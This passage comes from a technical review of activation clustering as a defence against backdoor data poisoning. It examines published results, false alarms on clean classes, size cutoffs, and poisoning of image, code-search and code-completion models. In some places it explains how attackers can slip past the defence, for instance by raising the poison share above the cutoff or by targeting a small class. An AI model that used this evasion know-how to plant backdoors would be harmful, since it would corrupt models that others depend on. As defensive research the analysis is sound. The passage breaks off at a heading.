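| TrojanVision | FastICA | 10 | A cluster with less than 35% of the class, if the silhouette score is high enough (threshold 0.1) |
| BackdoorBench | PCA | Adjustable | A choice of tests based on size, distance or silhouette score |
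| Tamang | PCA | 10 | A cluster with at most 35% of the class |

Chen and colleagues' paper recommends ICA, but the toolbox it points to uses PCA by default. Users can switch to FastICA or to t-SNE, a method designed mainly for plotting high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions.

The last column matters more, because two papers can both report results for "activation clustering" and disagree because they used different rules on the same split. If the smaller cluster holds 40 percent of its class, the toolbox's default marks it as poison, while TrojanVision and Tamang's program do not. TrojanVision also switches to a faster, approximate version of k-means when the defender supplies only part of the training set, which could change the split.

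### The 2018 results

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. For the MNIST digits, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned image carried the label of the next digit, so every class contained poison. With 10 percent of each class poisoned, two-means separated poisoned from clean images with an accuracy of 99.97 percent and an F1 score of 99.96 percent. They report nearly identical results at 15 and 33 percent.

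But the scores for some individual digits don't fit a poisoned share of 10 percent. For images labelled 0, the accuracy was 99.89 percent and the F1 score was 99.83 percent. If a tenth of the images were poisoned, an error rate of 0.11 percent would limit the F1 score to about 99.5 percent. The reported score requires a poisoned share of about 30 percent or more, so these figures may come from the 33 percent test. If so, the evidence for near-perfect separation at 10 percent is mainly the statement that the results were similar.

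The road signs came from LISA, a collection of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers cut out the signs, scaled them to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes. They then repeated the BadNets attack by adding a picture of a Post-it note to the stop signs. Two-means made no errors when the share of poisoned examples was 15 or 33 percent. The researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor with a share of 10 percent or less, so this experiment doesn't show how well two-means works at those levels.

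The film reviews came from Rotten Tomatoes. The researchers took positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end and labelled them negative. Two-means again made no errors, with poison at about 10 percent of the negative class. In one run, the two clusters contained 4,798 and 479 reviews. This is the best evidence in the paper that two-means can isolate poison when it makes up around a tenth of a class, though a made-up word that appears only in poisoned reviews is easy for a network to learn.

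The tests with merged digits and warning signs are harder for two-means clustering, because several natural subgroups or several sources of poison could produce more than two groups of activations. The table gives the scores for all five tests.

| Source of the poison | Target class | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6s | 7s, 8s and 9s merged into one class | 99.93% | 99.78% |
| The merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s | 0s | 99.98% | 99.95% |
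| 7s, 8s and 9s | 0s | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| 4s, 5s and 6s | The merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s | 99.9% | 99.68% |
| Stop signs and speed limits | Warning signs | 100% | 100% |

These scores fit the poison share of about 15 percent that the researchers report for their merged-digit experiments. For the warning signs, they raised the share to 30 percent so the network would learn both backdoors more easily.

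The large amounts of poison made these tests easier. At a share of 15 percent, the rough condition requires a distance of 2.2 standard deviations if the class follows a bell curve and 2.8 if it consists of two tight groups, so even a very uneven class adds little to the required distance. At 1 percent, the distances are 8 and 10, and the same subgroups could cause much more trouble. None of the 2018 experiments tested such small shares.

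All these scores measure how well two-means separates poisoned from clean examples in classes that contain both. They don't measure how many clean examples the method would flag in a class without poison.

### Several attacks at once

Chen and colleagues used poison from several source classes, but always from one attacker. A dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers with different triggers, since anyone can add material to it. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tested this case on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

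The experiment used seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Two changed a few pixels or a single pixel in a corner, three blended noise, a dimple pattern or stripes into the whole image, one altered the image's frequencies, and one, Narcissus, used a trigger that the attacker had optimised to work with very little poison. Each attack had its own target class. The striped images kept their correct labels. The defender ran activation clustering with the silhouette score and default settings, removed the suspect images and trained a new network, a ResNet-50.

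The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in percent, with each attack alone and with all seven together.

| Attack | Alone, no defence | Alone, activation clustering | Together, no defence | Together, activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.9 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Single pixel | 67.1 | 54.6 | 35.0 | 49.2 |
| Blended noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Blended dimples | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
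| Blended stripes | 18.9 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Narcissus | 75.6 | 91.0 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| Frequency | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Average | 79.2 | 66.3 | 81.1 | 83.2 |

With all seven attacks present, activation clustering was no better than no defence. On GTSRB, with six attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 89.2 to 88.8 percent.

On CIFAR-10, activation clustering failed to stop six of the seven attacks even when each was used alone, so the number of attacks doesn't explain most of its failures. It removed the frequency attack's backdoor almost completely when that was the only attack, but had almost no effect on it when the other six were present. The same happened with the patch attack on GTSRB, whose success rate after the defence was 0.2 percent alone and 95.0 percent alongside other attacks.

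Alex and colleagues suggest that existing defences fail because their assumptions don't suit the complexity of several attacks at once. Several kinds of poison in one class can't explain why activation clustering failed, because each attack had a different target class. The attacks on other classes must have affected the split or the silhouette score in some other way, perhaps by changing what the network learned.

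The amount of poison explains only some of the results. Narcissus used 25 poisoned images, or about 0.5 percent of its target class. By the rough condition, these images would have to lie more than 11 standard deviations from the clean ones. Most of the other attacks poisoned 500 images, around 9 percent of a class, which requires a distance of only about 2.8 standard deviations.

The patch result is harder to reconcile with Tamang's, where activation clustering caught 92 percent of the poisoned images in a similar attack at the same dataset poisoning rate. The networks, the patches and the rules for flagging a cluster all differed. Alex and colleagues also measured whether the backdoor survived retraining, which is a tougher test than counting the poisoned images caught. If a detector catches 92 percent of 500 poisoned images, 40 remain, which may be enough to preserve part of the backdoor.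 Alex and colleagues don't report how much poison the method removed, so the poor result could come from the split, the silhouette rule or the few poisoned images left over.

The paper's own defence, BaDLoss, tracks how the network's error on each image changes during training and compares this with the pattern for images known to be clean. With all attacks present, it cut the average attack success rate to 8.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10.3 percent on GTSRB. But it needs 250 images known to be clean and discards 40 percent of the training set.

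A different problem arises if two attackers choose the same target class. Suppose each supplies 5 percent of the class, and their triggers move the activations the same distance $D$ in perpendicular directions. Putting both groups of poison in one cluster lowers the average squared distance by $0.045D^2$, while isolating only one group lowers it by about $0.048D^2$. The best split would therefore separate one attacker's poison and leave the other's among the clean examples. A defender could remove the first group, retrain and run the method again, but the 2018 procedure stops after one pass.

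## What the split does when a class is clean

An attack with one target class leaves the other classes clean, which is nine of the ten in CIFAR-10 or 42 of the 43 in the German traffic sign dataset. Two-means splits every class in two, whether or not it contains poison. The defender gets ten or 43 pairs of clusters and can pick out the poisoned pair only if it looks different from the clean ones.

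### Why a round cloud splits near the middle

Suppose a clean class forms a single round cloud that thins out equally in all directions from its centre. Two-means places its boundary halfway between the averages of the two clusters. If the boundary runs through the centre, the two halves mirror each other and their averages are equally far from the boundary, so it stays where it is.

If the boundary starts off-centre, the algorithm moves it towards the centre. Take a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and put the boundary at 0.5. The 31 percent of examples above it average 1.14, and the 69 percent below it average −0.51. The algorithm then moves the boundary to 0.32, halfway between those averages. The next round moves it to 0.20, and later rounds keep moving it towards 0, where each cluster holds half the class.

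Bharath, Pozdnyakov and Dey (2012), in *Asymptotics of a Clustering Criterion for Smooth Distributions*, state that, in general, one-dimensional data from a symmetric distribution with one peak and a finite variance splits in half. Exceptions exist, such as a heavy-tailed distribution for which every split is equally good, but the even split was the single best one for every light-tailed distribution they checked.

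If a class's activations follow a bell curve, the variance of a cluster's share across random samples is about 0.69 divided by the number of examples. With 5,000 examples, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, so in about 95 percent of such classes the smaller cluster would hold at least 47.6 percent of the examples. Chance alone can't produce a 70/30 split in a bell-shaped class of this size.

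If a class's activations form a perfectly round cloud in ten dimensions, every cut through the centre is equally good. The random starting centroids in k-means then determine which examples are grouped together, so two runs on the same class could return halves of similar size with quite different members. FastICA makes this more likely because it rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

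### Skew and natural subgroups

A long tail on one side makes the split uneven. The examples in the tail pull one cluster's average far out, which moves the boundary outward and leaves only a few examples beyond it. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) gives the best cluster centres for several standard distributions, and these centres determine the boundaries and cluster sizes.

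| Distribution | Cluster centres | Boundary | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | −0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 50% |
| Gamma (moderate skew) | 0.93 and 2.74 | 1.83 | 27% |
| Exponential (stronger skew) | 0.59 and 2.59 | 1.59 | 20% |
| Beta of the second kind (very long tail) | 0.37 and 3.10 | 1.73 | 5% |

None of these distributions contains a separate group, so a clean class with no subgroups could produce a cluster as small as one made up of poisoned examples. Real activations are likely to have some skew, because a neuron that replaces negative values with zero can output zero for many examples and a range of positive values for the rest.

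Natural subgroups can also make a split uneven. Bharath and colleagues give the example of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, whose durations fall into two groups. The best split puts 97 eruptions (36 percent) in one cluster and 175 (64 percent) in the other.

Subgroups matter here only if the network's activations preserve them. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a network on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images, a task that never required it to distinguish aeroplanes from dogs.

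The last-layer activations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, ran two-means within each merged class, and trained a simple classifier using the resulting clusters as labels. The classifier reached 93 percent accuracy on the ten original classes, about as good as a network trained with the real labels. The subgroups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

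In a clean class, two-means can split only on natural variation, which weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that such variation should matter little. In their merged-digit experiments, the poison outweighed the natural subgroups. Aeroplanes and dogs are equally common in CIFAR-10, so a class that merged them would split about evenly, but a distinctive subgroup that makes up 10 percent of a class could form a 10 percent cluster.

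K-means is biased against very small clusters. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes a "uniform effect", in which k-means produces clusters of similar size even when the true groups differ greatly in size. This helps the defender in clean classes but makes two-means worse at isolating small amounts of poison.

### The ten clean classes of 2018

Chen and colleagues report cluster sizes for ten classes from networks trained without poison.

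| Clean class | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 47% |
| MNIST 1 | 42% |
| MNIST 2 | 43% |
| MNIST 3 | 44% |
| MNIST 4 | 30% |
| MNIST 5 | 37% |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 30% |
| Speed-limit signs | 37% |
| Warning signs | 45% |
| Negative film reviews | 44% |

The smaller cluster contains 39.9 percent of the class on average. Chen and colleagues describe the splits as often relatively close to even, with 70/30 as the worst case. Six of the ten splits are relatively close to even, with smaller clusters of 42 to 47 percent. In the other four, the smaller cluster contains between 30 and 37 percent.

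Each MNIST digit has about 6,000 training images, so chance would not produce a 30 percent cluster for the digit 4 if the activations followed a bell curve. Skew or subgroups must be responsible. In the merged class, the smaller cluster held 30 percent of the images, close to the third that each digit contributes, so two-means may have separated one digit from the other two. Chen and colleagues don't say which images that cluster contained.

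Ten classes are a small sample, and a defender facing a real attack will get the clean classes' activations from a backdoored network. The paper has only one picture of that situation, which shows the positive film reviews in the network trained on poisoned negative reviews. They do not form two distinct groups, but the paper doesn't give their cluster sizes.

### Deleting the smaller cluster every time

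The simplest rule is to treat the smaller cluster of every class as poison. This is the default in IBM's toolbox, and TrojanVision and BackdoorBench offer it as an option. *SCRUB-FL*, from June 2026, also treats the "smaller or more isolated" cluster in each class as suspicious, but it uses the flagged examples to train a network that generates artificial ones.

A user who always deleted the smaller cluster would lose between 30 and 47 percent of each clean class, given the cluster sizes from 2018. In a clean dataset of ten classes with 5,000 images each, the average loss of 39.9 percent would remove 19,950 of the 50,000 images.

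The rule is almost as wasteful when the data contains poison. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one of the ten classes, and two-means isolates them perfectly. The user deletes those 500 along with about 17,955 clean images from the other nine classes, so about 97 percent of the deleted images are clean.

Deleting a clean cluster could also do more harm than deleting the same number of images at random, because the images in a cluster resemble one another. If the smaller cluster in the merged-digit class was one digit, deleting it would remove nearly every example of that digit, and the retrained network might no longer recognise it.

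### Runs without poison

A rule that flags only unusually small clusters should avoid most of this waste. In September 2026, Tamang tested a program that flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35 percent of its class. The tests used clean data from CIFAR-10 and a set of 4,708 chest X-rays labeled normal or pneumonia. For each dataset, Tamang trained the same small network five times, changing the random seed that determines its starting weights and other random choices in training.

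The program flagged no X-rays in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10 it flagged nothing in three runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The data contained no poison, so these are false positive rates of 3.5 and 3.0 percent.

Tamang does not explain the difference between the runs, but suggests that some networks may develop natural subgroups in their activations, for instance from near-duplicate images or visual subclasses within a label. Yang and colleagues make this more plausible with experiments showing that the natural structure of the images appears in the activations early in training, while structure based on the labels dominates later. Tamang trained for only ten passes through the data, which may have left more of the natural structure in place.

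Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the 1,731 flagged images equal 34.6 percent of one class and the 1,499 equal 30.0 percent, both just under the 35 percent cutoff. Most likely, a single class in each run split a little more unevenly than the rest. Tamang doesn't report the flagged images by class, so this is an inference, but it fits the 2018 results, where the smaller clusters in clean classes held 30 to 47 percent of the images.

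It would also explain why the result changes so abruptly between seeds. If a class's smaller cluster holds 36 percent of its images in one run and 34.6 percent in another, false alarms jump from zero to more than 1,700. The overall false positive rate of about 3 percent would then be misleading, because one class would lose roughly a third of its images and the other nine would lose none.

False alarms seem to have been rarer in the CIFAR-10 runs that contained poison. Tamang's program also runs the spectral signatures method and records which images both methods flag. In the two clean runs with false alarms, both methods flagged some of the same clean images. In the ten runs with dataset poisoning rates of 1 or 5 percent, every image flagged by both was poisoned. In the five runs at 10 percent, activation clustering flagged nothing. A false alarm on a whole clean cluster would probably have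 shown up in these results.

### False alarms across many classes

Because the defender tests every class separately, a low false alarm rate per class can still produce frequent false alarms for the dataset as a whole. If a rule wrongly flags a share $q$ of clean classes, and the classes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among $k$ clean classes is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

| Clean classes wrongly flagged | At least one false alarm in 10 classes | At least one false alarm in 43 classes |
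|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 40% | 89% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

If each clean class has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, a defender would see at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of clean datasets with ten classes and 89 percent of those with 43. To keep the chance for the whole dataset down to 5 percent, the rate per class would have to be about 0.5 percent with ten classes and 0.12 percent with 43.

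The false alarm rate per clean class is uncertain. If each of Tamang's false alarms involved one class, the program wrongly flagged two of the 50 CIFAR-10 classes in the five clean runs, or 4 percent. If we also count the nine clean classes in each of the 15 poisoned runs, and assume no false alarms there, the rate falls to about 1 percent. But the same 35 percent cutoff would have flagged two of the ten clean classes from 2018, or 20 percent.

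The classes are also unlikely to be fully independent, since their activations all come from the same network. If a training run that produces one uneven split tends to produce others, fewer runs will have false alarms, but those that do will tend to have more of them. The average number per run stays the same either way. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent per class, it is about two for a clean dataset with 43 classes.

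### False alarms on source code

Code search and code completion models do not sort their inputs into classes, so there may be no classes to split by. Two-means then has to divide the whole dataset, where the poison is a much smaller share. For example, 500 poisoned examples added to 50,000 clean ones make up about 1 percent of the dataset, but they would make up 9 percent of a target class with 5,000 clean examples. By the rough condition for two-means, the poison would have to lie 8 standard deviations from the clean examples in the whole dataset, compared with 2.8 in the target class.

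Sun, Du and colleagues (2022) tested activation clustering on poison from *CoProtector*, a tool that lets open-source developers poison their own code to deter companies from training models on it without permission. Some of the poison corrupts the code to make the model worse, and some plants a backdoor that developers can later use to prove that a model was trained on the protected code. Sun and colleagues added both kinds, separately and combined, to 394,471 Java functions with comments. They then trained DeepCS, a model that finds code matching a written query, and tried to filter out the poison with activation clustering and spectral signatures.

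They report that in every setting at least 36.8 percent of the discarded examples were clean, and more than 89 percent were clean when poison was below 1 percent. They call this share the false positive rate, but it is one minus the precision. One of their results for activation clustering, 33.0 percent, is below the stated minimum.

When poison is scarce, a high share of clean examples among those discarded is partly unavoidable, since almost everything a poor detector discards will be clean. But activation clustering did little better when half the dataset was poisoned. It caught 37 to 49 percent of the poison, and 33 to 49 percent of the examples it discarded were clean, compared with the 50 percent expected from discarding at random.

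On the original, unpoisoned dataset, activation clustering discarded 194,065 examples, or 49.2 percent. This is close to the even split expected of a symmetric cloud of activations. Evidently, no size cutoff prevented the program from treating one half as poison.

Sun and colleagues found that filtering with activation clustering hurt a code search model more than the poison did. They measured how high the model ranked the right piece of code in its search results. Adding corrupted code equal to 10 percent of the dataset lowered this score by 7.3 percent. When they filtered the same mixture before training, the score was 34.9 percent lower than with the original data. The loss after filtering was 30.2 percent with 0.1 percent poison but only 4.8 percent with 1 percent poison, so it seems to have depended heavily on which examples fell in the discarded cluster.

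The choice of clustering algorithm seems to explain much of the wide range in Improta's results on clean code. Two-means produced the most false alarms. It flagged more than half of the data, so the program must have marked the larger cluster as poison. Hierarchical clustering produced the fewest, probably because it can put a few outliers in one cluster and everything else in the other.

Code completion gave similar results. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) planted files that made code-completion models suggest insecure options, such as an outdated encryption mode. They attacked two models, Pythia and one based on GPT-2, and in some tests targeted only a particular project's code. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by supplying examples from the attacker's poisoned files.

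In tests on code with eight combinations of model and attack, activation clustering caught 73 to 100 percent of the poison but also flagged 33.6 to 87.5 percent of the clean data, averaging 54 percent. In the best case, it caught all the poison and flagged a third of the clean files. In one of the attacks on GPT-2, it flagged 86 percent of the poison and 81 percent of the clean data, which is barely better than chance. Spectral signatures also had high false positive rates in the same tests, from 17.8 to 89.8 percent.

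## Judging a cluster by its relative size

A defender can avoid many false alarms by checking how small the smaller cluster is before deleting it. Chen and colleagues propose this as a faster alternative to retraining the network, since it only requires counting the examples in each cluster. If two-means splits a class into clusters $A$ and $B$, the relative cluster size is

$$s = \frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{|A| + |B|}$$

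The defender chooses a cutoff $\tau$ and flags the smaller cluster as poison if $s < \tau$. The cutoff should be the largest share of a class that the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned. Chen and colleagues don't recommend a value, but TrojanVision and Tamang both use 35 percent.

Suppose a class contains 5,000 genuine speed-limit signs and 500 poisoned stop signs, and two-means separates them perfectly. The smaller cluster holds 9 percent of the class, so the defender flags it. If a clean class splits into 2,350 and 2,650 images, the smaller cluster holds 47 percent, so the defender does not flag it.

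This rule depends on three assumptions:

1. Poisoned examples are a minority of the class.
2. The split follows the poison, so one cluster contains nearly all the poisoned examples and very few clean ones.
3. Clean classes split more evenly than poisoned ones.

Small errors in the split matter when the amount of poison is close to the cutoff. If 34 percent of a class is poisoned and 2 percent of the clean examples land in the poison's cluster, that cluster holds 35.3 percent of the class. A defender who flags only clusters smaller than 35 percent would flag nothing, even though the split is almost perfect and less than 35 percent of the class is poisoned.

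### Do clean classes split more evenly?

Chen and colleagues compared ten poisoned classes with clean versions of the same classes. The smaller cluster held 15 percent of the examples in eight of the poisoned classes and 9 percent in the film reviews, but 29 percent in the warning signs. Among the clean classes, it held 30 percent for both the digit 4 and the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, and more for the others.

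Every clean class in this comparison therefore split more evenly than every poisoned one, but a defender would have needed a cutoff between 29 and 30 percent to sort all 20 classes correctly.

The gap also depended on how much poison the researchers added. They poisoned 30 percent of the warning signs and 15 percent of most other classes, and the smaller clusters were almost exactly those sizes. Clustering was nearly error-free in their MNIST test with 33 percent poison, so the smaller cluster in each poisoned class must have held about 33 percent of the class. In the two most uneven clean classes, the smaller cluster held 30 percent, so no cutoff would have sorted everything correctly if the comparison had included them.

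When two-means separates poisoned from clean examples well, the attacker controls the size of the smaller cluster in a poisoned class by choosing how much poison to add. Enough poison can make the class split as evenly as a clean one.

Clean classes can also split far more unevenly than the ten from 2018. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of malware classifiers, reports that the malware class split 4/96 in networks trained without poison.

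### From a share of the dataset to a share of the class

The cutoff applies to the within-class poison share, but papers often report the dataset poisoning rate, and a defender may also find it easier to estimate how much of the whole dataset an attacker controls. Tamang gives a formula for converting one to the other. Let $p$ be the dataset poisoning rate and $q$ the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. If the attacker alters and relabels images from other classes, the target class grows to a share $q + p$ of the dataset, of which $p$ is poison. The within-class poison share is therefore

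$$\frac{p}{q + p}$$

The same dataset poisoning rate can produce very different shares, depending on the number of classes.

| Dataset poisoning rate | Two equal classes | Ten equal classes | 43 equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| 5% | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% | 81% |

An attacker who poisons 5 percent of a dataset can supply a third of one class if the dataset has ten classes of equal size, and two thirds if it has 43. If the classes differ in size, the attacker can reach a high share with fewer poisoned examples by targeting a small class.

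The formula changes slightly if the attacker adds new examples instead of relabelling existing ones, as Chen and colleagues did. The clean part of the target class then makes up $q(1-p)$ of the enlarged dataset, and the poisoned share of the class is $p/(p + q(1-p))$. With ten equal classes, poisoning 5 percent of the dataset gives a share of 34.5 percent, just below the usual cutoff. Poisoning 10 percent gives 52.6 percent, so most of the class is poisoned.

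Rearranging Tamang's formula gives the dataset poisoning rate at which a perfectly isolated poison cluster reaches the cutoff:

$$p = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,q$$

With a cutoff of 35 percent, an attacker must poison 5.4 percent of a dataset with ten equal classes to get past the cutoff, but only 1.25 percent of a dataset with 43. In CIFAR-10, this means relabeling about 2,700 images. The attacker escapes detection by adding more poison, although one would expect a stealthy attack to use less.

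### Poisoned runs with a 35 percent cutoff

Tamang ran experiments with poisoned data on either side of this limit. The attack added a white 3-by-3-pixel patch near the bottom right corner of images from other classes and relabelled them as the target class. Tamang trained five networks at each dataset poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 and on the chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the target class was the normal images, which made up 25.8 percent of the dataset before the attack.

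| Dataset | Dataset poisoning rate | Within-class poison share | Mean true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.996 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.998 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.995 |

The results at a 10 percent poisoning rate show why the poison's share of the target class matters. On the X-rays, poison made up 28 percent of the target class, and the program flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the same rate meant that poison made up half of the target class, and the program flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, even though the backdoor worked almost every time.

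The CIFAR-10 runs with 5 percent of the dataset poisoned were probably close to failing as well. The target class contained 7,500 images, 2,500 of them poisoned, and the program caught about 2,400. The flagged cluster therefore held at least 32 percent of the class on average, within three percentage points of the cutoff. If the attacker had poisoned 6 percent of the dataset, poisoned images would have made up 37.5 percent of the class, and the program would not have flagged them even if it had separated them accurately.

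Tamang did not inspect the clusters that the program left unflagged, so the cause of the failure at 10 percent is uncertain. Two-means may have separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, leaving about half the class in each cluster, or it may have mixed them in two clusters of similar size. The program would flag nothing in either case. Tamang calls the cutoff explanation consistent with the results but unconfirmed.

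Spectral signatures also failed at 10 percent, with an AUC of 0.545, although the method does not use a size cutoff. Tamang does not explain this failure, but it could result from how the method scores examples. Each score is the squared distance from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both groups get similar scores.

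At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the method's AUC was 0.811, which suggests that the direction of greatest variation ran roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one. If the same was true at 10 percent, two-means should have separated the groups fairly well. It therefore seems more likely that two-means produced a good split that the cutoff suppressed than that it produced a bad one, but only inspecting the clusters could confirm this.

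### Detection as the poison share grows

Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of poison shares within a class on MNIST. They added a 3-by-3-pixel pattern to digits from other classes and relabelled them as the target class. At each share, they repeated the attack with each of the ten digits as the target.

They also had to choose a cutoff for activation clustering. To treat it the same way as the rival methods, they used 100 clean images per class and chose the cutoff that brought the average false positive rate on those images closest to 5 percent.

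| Within-class poison share | Mean AUC | Poison caught at the chosen cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 39.5% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79.2% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 99.4% |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0% |

The method flagged no clean images in the target class at any of these shares. The results were very similar when the trigger was a gradual change in brightness across the whole image.

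The method works well only when the share of poison is in the middle of the range. At lower shares, the average detection rate rises gradually, from 9.9 to 39.5 to 79.2 percent, but in any single attack the method probably catches either almost all the poison or none of it. These averages would result if it caught about 99 percent of the poison for one, four and eight of the ten target digits, and none for the rest.

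The result at 35.9 percent looks contradictory, because the AUC is nearly perfect but the method catches nothing. The explanation lies in how the AUC works for this rule. In a single class, changing the cutoff never changes which examples are in the smaller cluster. It only determines whether the defender flags that cluster. The curve of true against false positive rates therefore has one point between its two ends, and if straight lines connect the points, the area under it is

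$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of poisoned and clean examples in the smaller cluster. If the smaller cluster holds 99.4 percent of the poison and no clean examples, the AUC is 0.997, exactly as Guo and colleagues report at a share of 18.6 percent. If it holds equal shares of both, the AUC is 0.5. The AUC thus measures how well two-means split the class, but not whether the cutoff was in the right place.

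The formula also helps distinguish the causes of failure. At 2.5 percent, the AUC is close to 0.5 because the split barely separates poison from clean data. At 35.9 percent, the split is excellent but the cutoff is too low. At 55 percent, the AUC is close to zero because the smaller cluster contains nearly all the clean images and almost no poison.

### Too little poison to isolate

When a class contains very little poison, two-means tends to split the clean examples instead of separating them from the poisoned ones. By the rough condition for isolating poison, the poisoned examples must lie about 5.1 standard deviations from the clean ones when they make up 2.5 percent of the class, compared with 2.7 when they make up 9.6 percent. If they are closer than this, the size of the smaller cluster depends mainly on natural variation in the class and is a poor indicator of poison.

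No cutoff can solve this problem, because neither cluster matches the poison well. A low cutoff leaves the class unflagged, and a high one removes many clean examples but leaves much of the poison. A different clustering algorithm can help. Guo and colleagues' density-based method, which also uses clean examples, had an AUC of 0.949 in the same MNIST test at 2.5 percent.

Two-means has no fixed minimum share below which it fails, because the distance between poisoned and clean activations also matters. Tamang's program caught nearly all the poison in the X-rays at a share of 4 percent. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) found that results varied widely even at the same share. They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 using nine pairs of source and target classes and two triggers, a faint image laid over the whole picture and a single coloured pixel. Each of the 18 attacks used 500 poisoned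 images, about 9 percent of the target class.

Activation clustering caught anywhere from 6.4 to 97.4 percent of the poison. The size of the smaller cluster can be worked out from the shares of poisoned and clean images that the method flagged. These five attacks show the range:

| Trigger and class pair | Poison caught | Clean images flagged | Implied size of smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint image, pair 3 | 93.4% | 0.2% | 9% |
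| Single pixel, pair 5 | 92.4% | 14.2% | 21% |
| Faint image, pair 2 | 96.2% | 26.6% | 33% |
| Faint image, pair 7 | 6.4% | 40.8% | 38% |
| Faint image, pair 8 | 45.2% | 50.0% | 50% |

If clustering had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, the smaller cluster would have held about 9 percent of its class in every attack. That happened in only four of the 18 attacks. A defender using a 35 percent cutoff would have flagged ten of the 18 target classes, but in six of them, most of the flagged images would have been clean.

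Such an alarm can be misleading, as in the attack on pair 2. The flagged cluster contains 481 of the 500 poisoned images along with about 1,330 clean ones. The alarm is correct in that the class contains poison, but nearly three quarters of the images the defender would delete are clean. With pair 8, the smaller cluster holds half the class, so the defender would not flag it.

Chan and Ong suggest that CIFAR-10 is harder than the datasets from 2018 because some of its classes look alike. A poisoned cat image labelled "dog" may activate the network much like a real dog image, and two-means would then find little separation between them.

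How well the method works also depends on the trigger. *ASSET* (2023), which introduces a rival detector, tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. Clustering removed only 84 of them when the trigger was a small patch, but 451 when it was blended into the whole image. Hou and colleagues got the reverse result, so neither kind of trigger is reliably easier to detect.

Other clustering algorithms can fail in the same way. *ASSET* warns that a Gaussian mixture model with two components tends to split the clean examples between both components when few examples are poisoned.

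### A badly placed cutoff

When the poison share was 35.9 percent, Guo and colleagues' clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, and the method failed only because the cutoff was below that share. The same method caught almost all the poisoned examples at 25.8 percent, so the cutoff was probably between these two values.

The target false positive rate of 5 percent may explain the choice of cutoff. With ten equal classes, flagging one clean cluster that holds 40 percent of its class raises the overall false positive rate by 4 percentage points, so the target allows about one clean class to be flagged. This places the cutoff near the size of the smaller cluster in the most uneven clean class, which was 30 percent of the class in the 2018 experiments.

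A higher cutoff could catch more poisoned classes but would also flag more clean ones. The next table applies four cutoffs to the 2018 cluster sizes. Its last column gives the highest dataset poisoning rate at which each cutoff still catches the poison, assuming ten equally sized classes and that two-means isolates the poison perfectly.

| Cutoff | Poisoned classes flagged | Clean classes flagged | Highest dataset poisoning rate |
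|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.5% |
| 35% | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5.4% |
| 40% | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10% |

A cutoff of 40 percent would have detected the poison that Guo and colleagues missed, but it would also have flagged four of the ten clean classes from 2018. A cutoff of 50 percent is practically the same as the default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

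Guo and colleagues conclude that no single threshold makes activation clustering work at every poison share. The defender needs a reason to rule out large amounts of poison, such as knowing how much data each supplier contributed. Even then, a small share of the whole dataset may be a large share of one class. If a supplier provides 2 percent of a dataset with 43 equal classes and gives all its images the same label, it can supply nearly half of that class, and a 35 percent cutoff would be too low to catch this.

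### A poisoned majority

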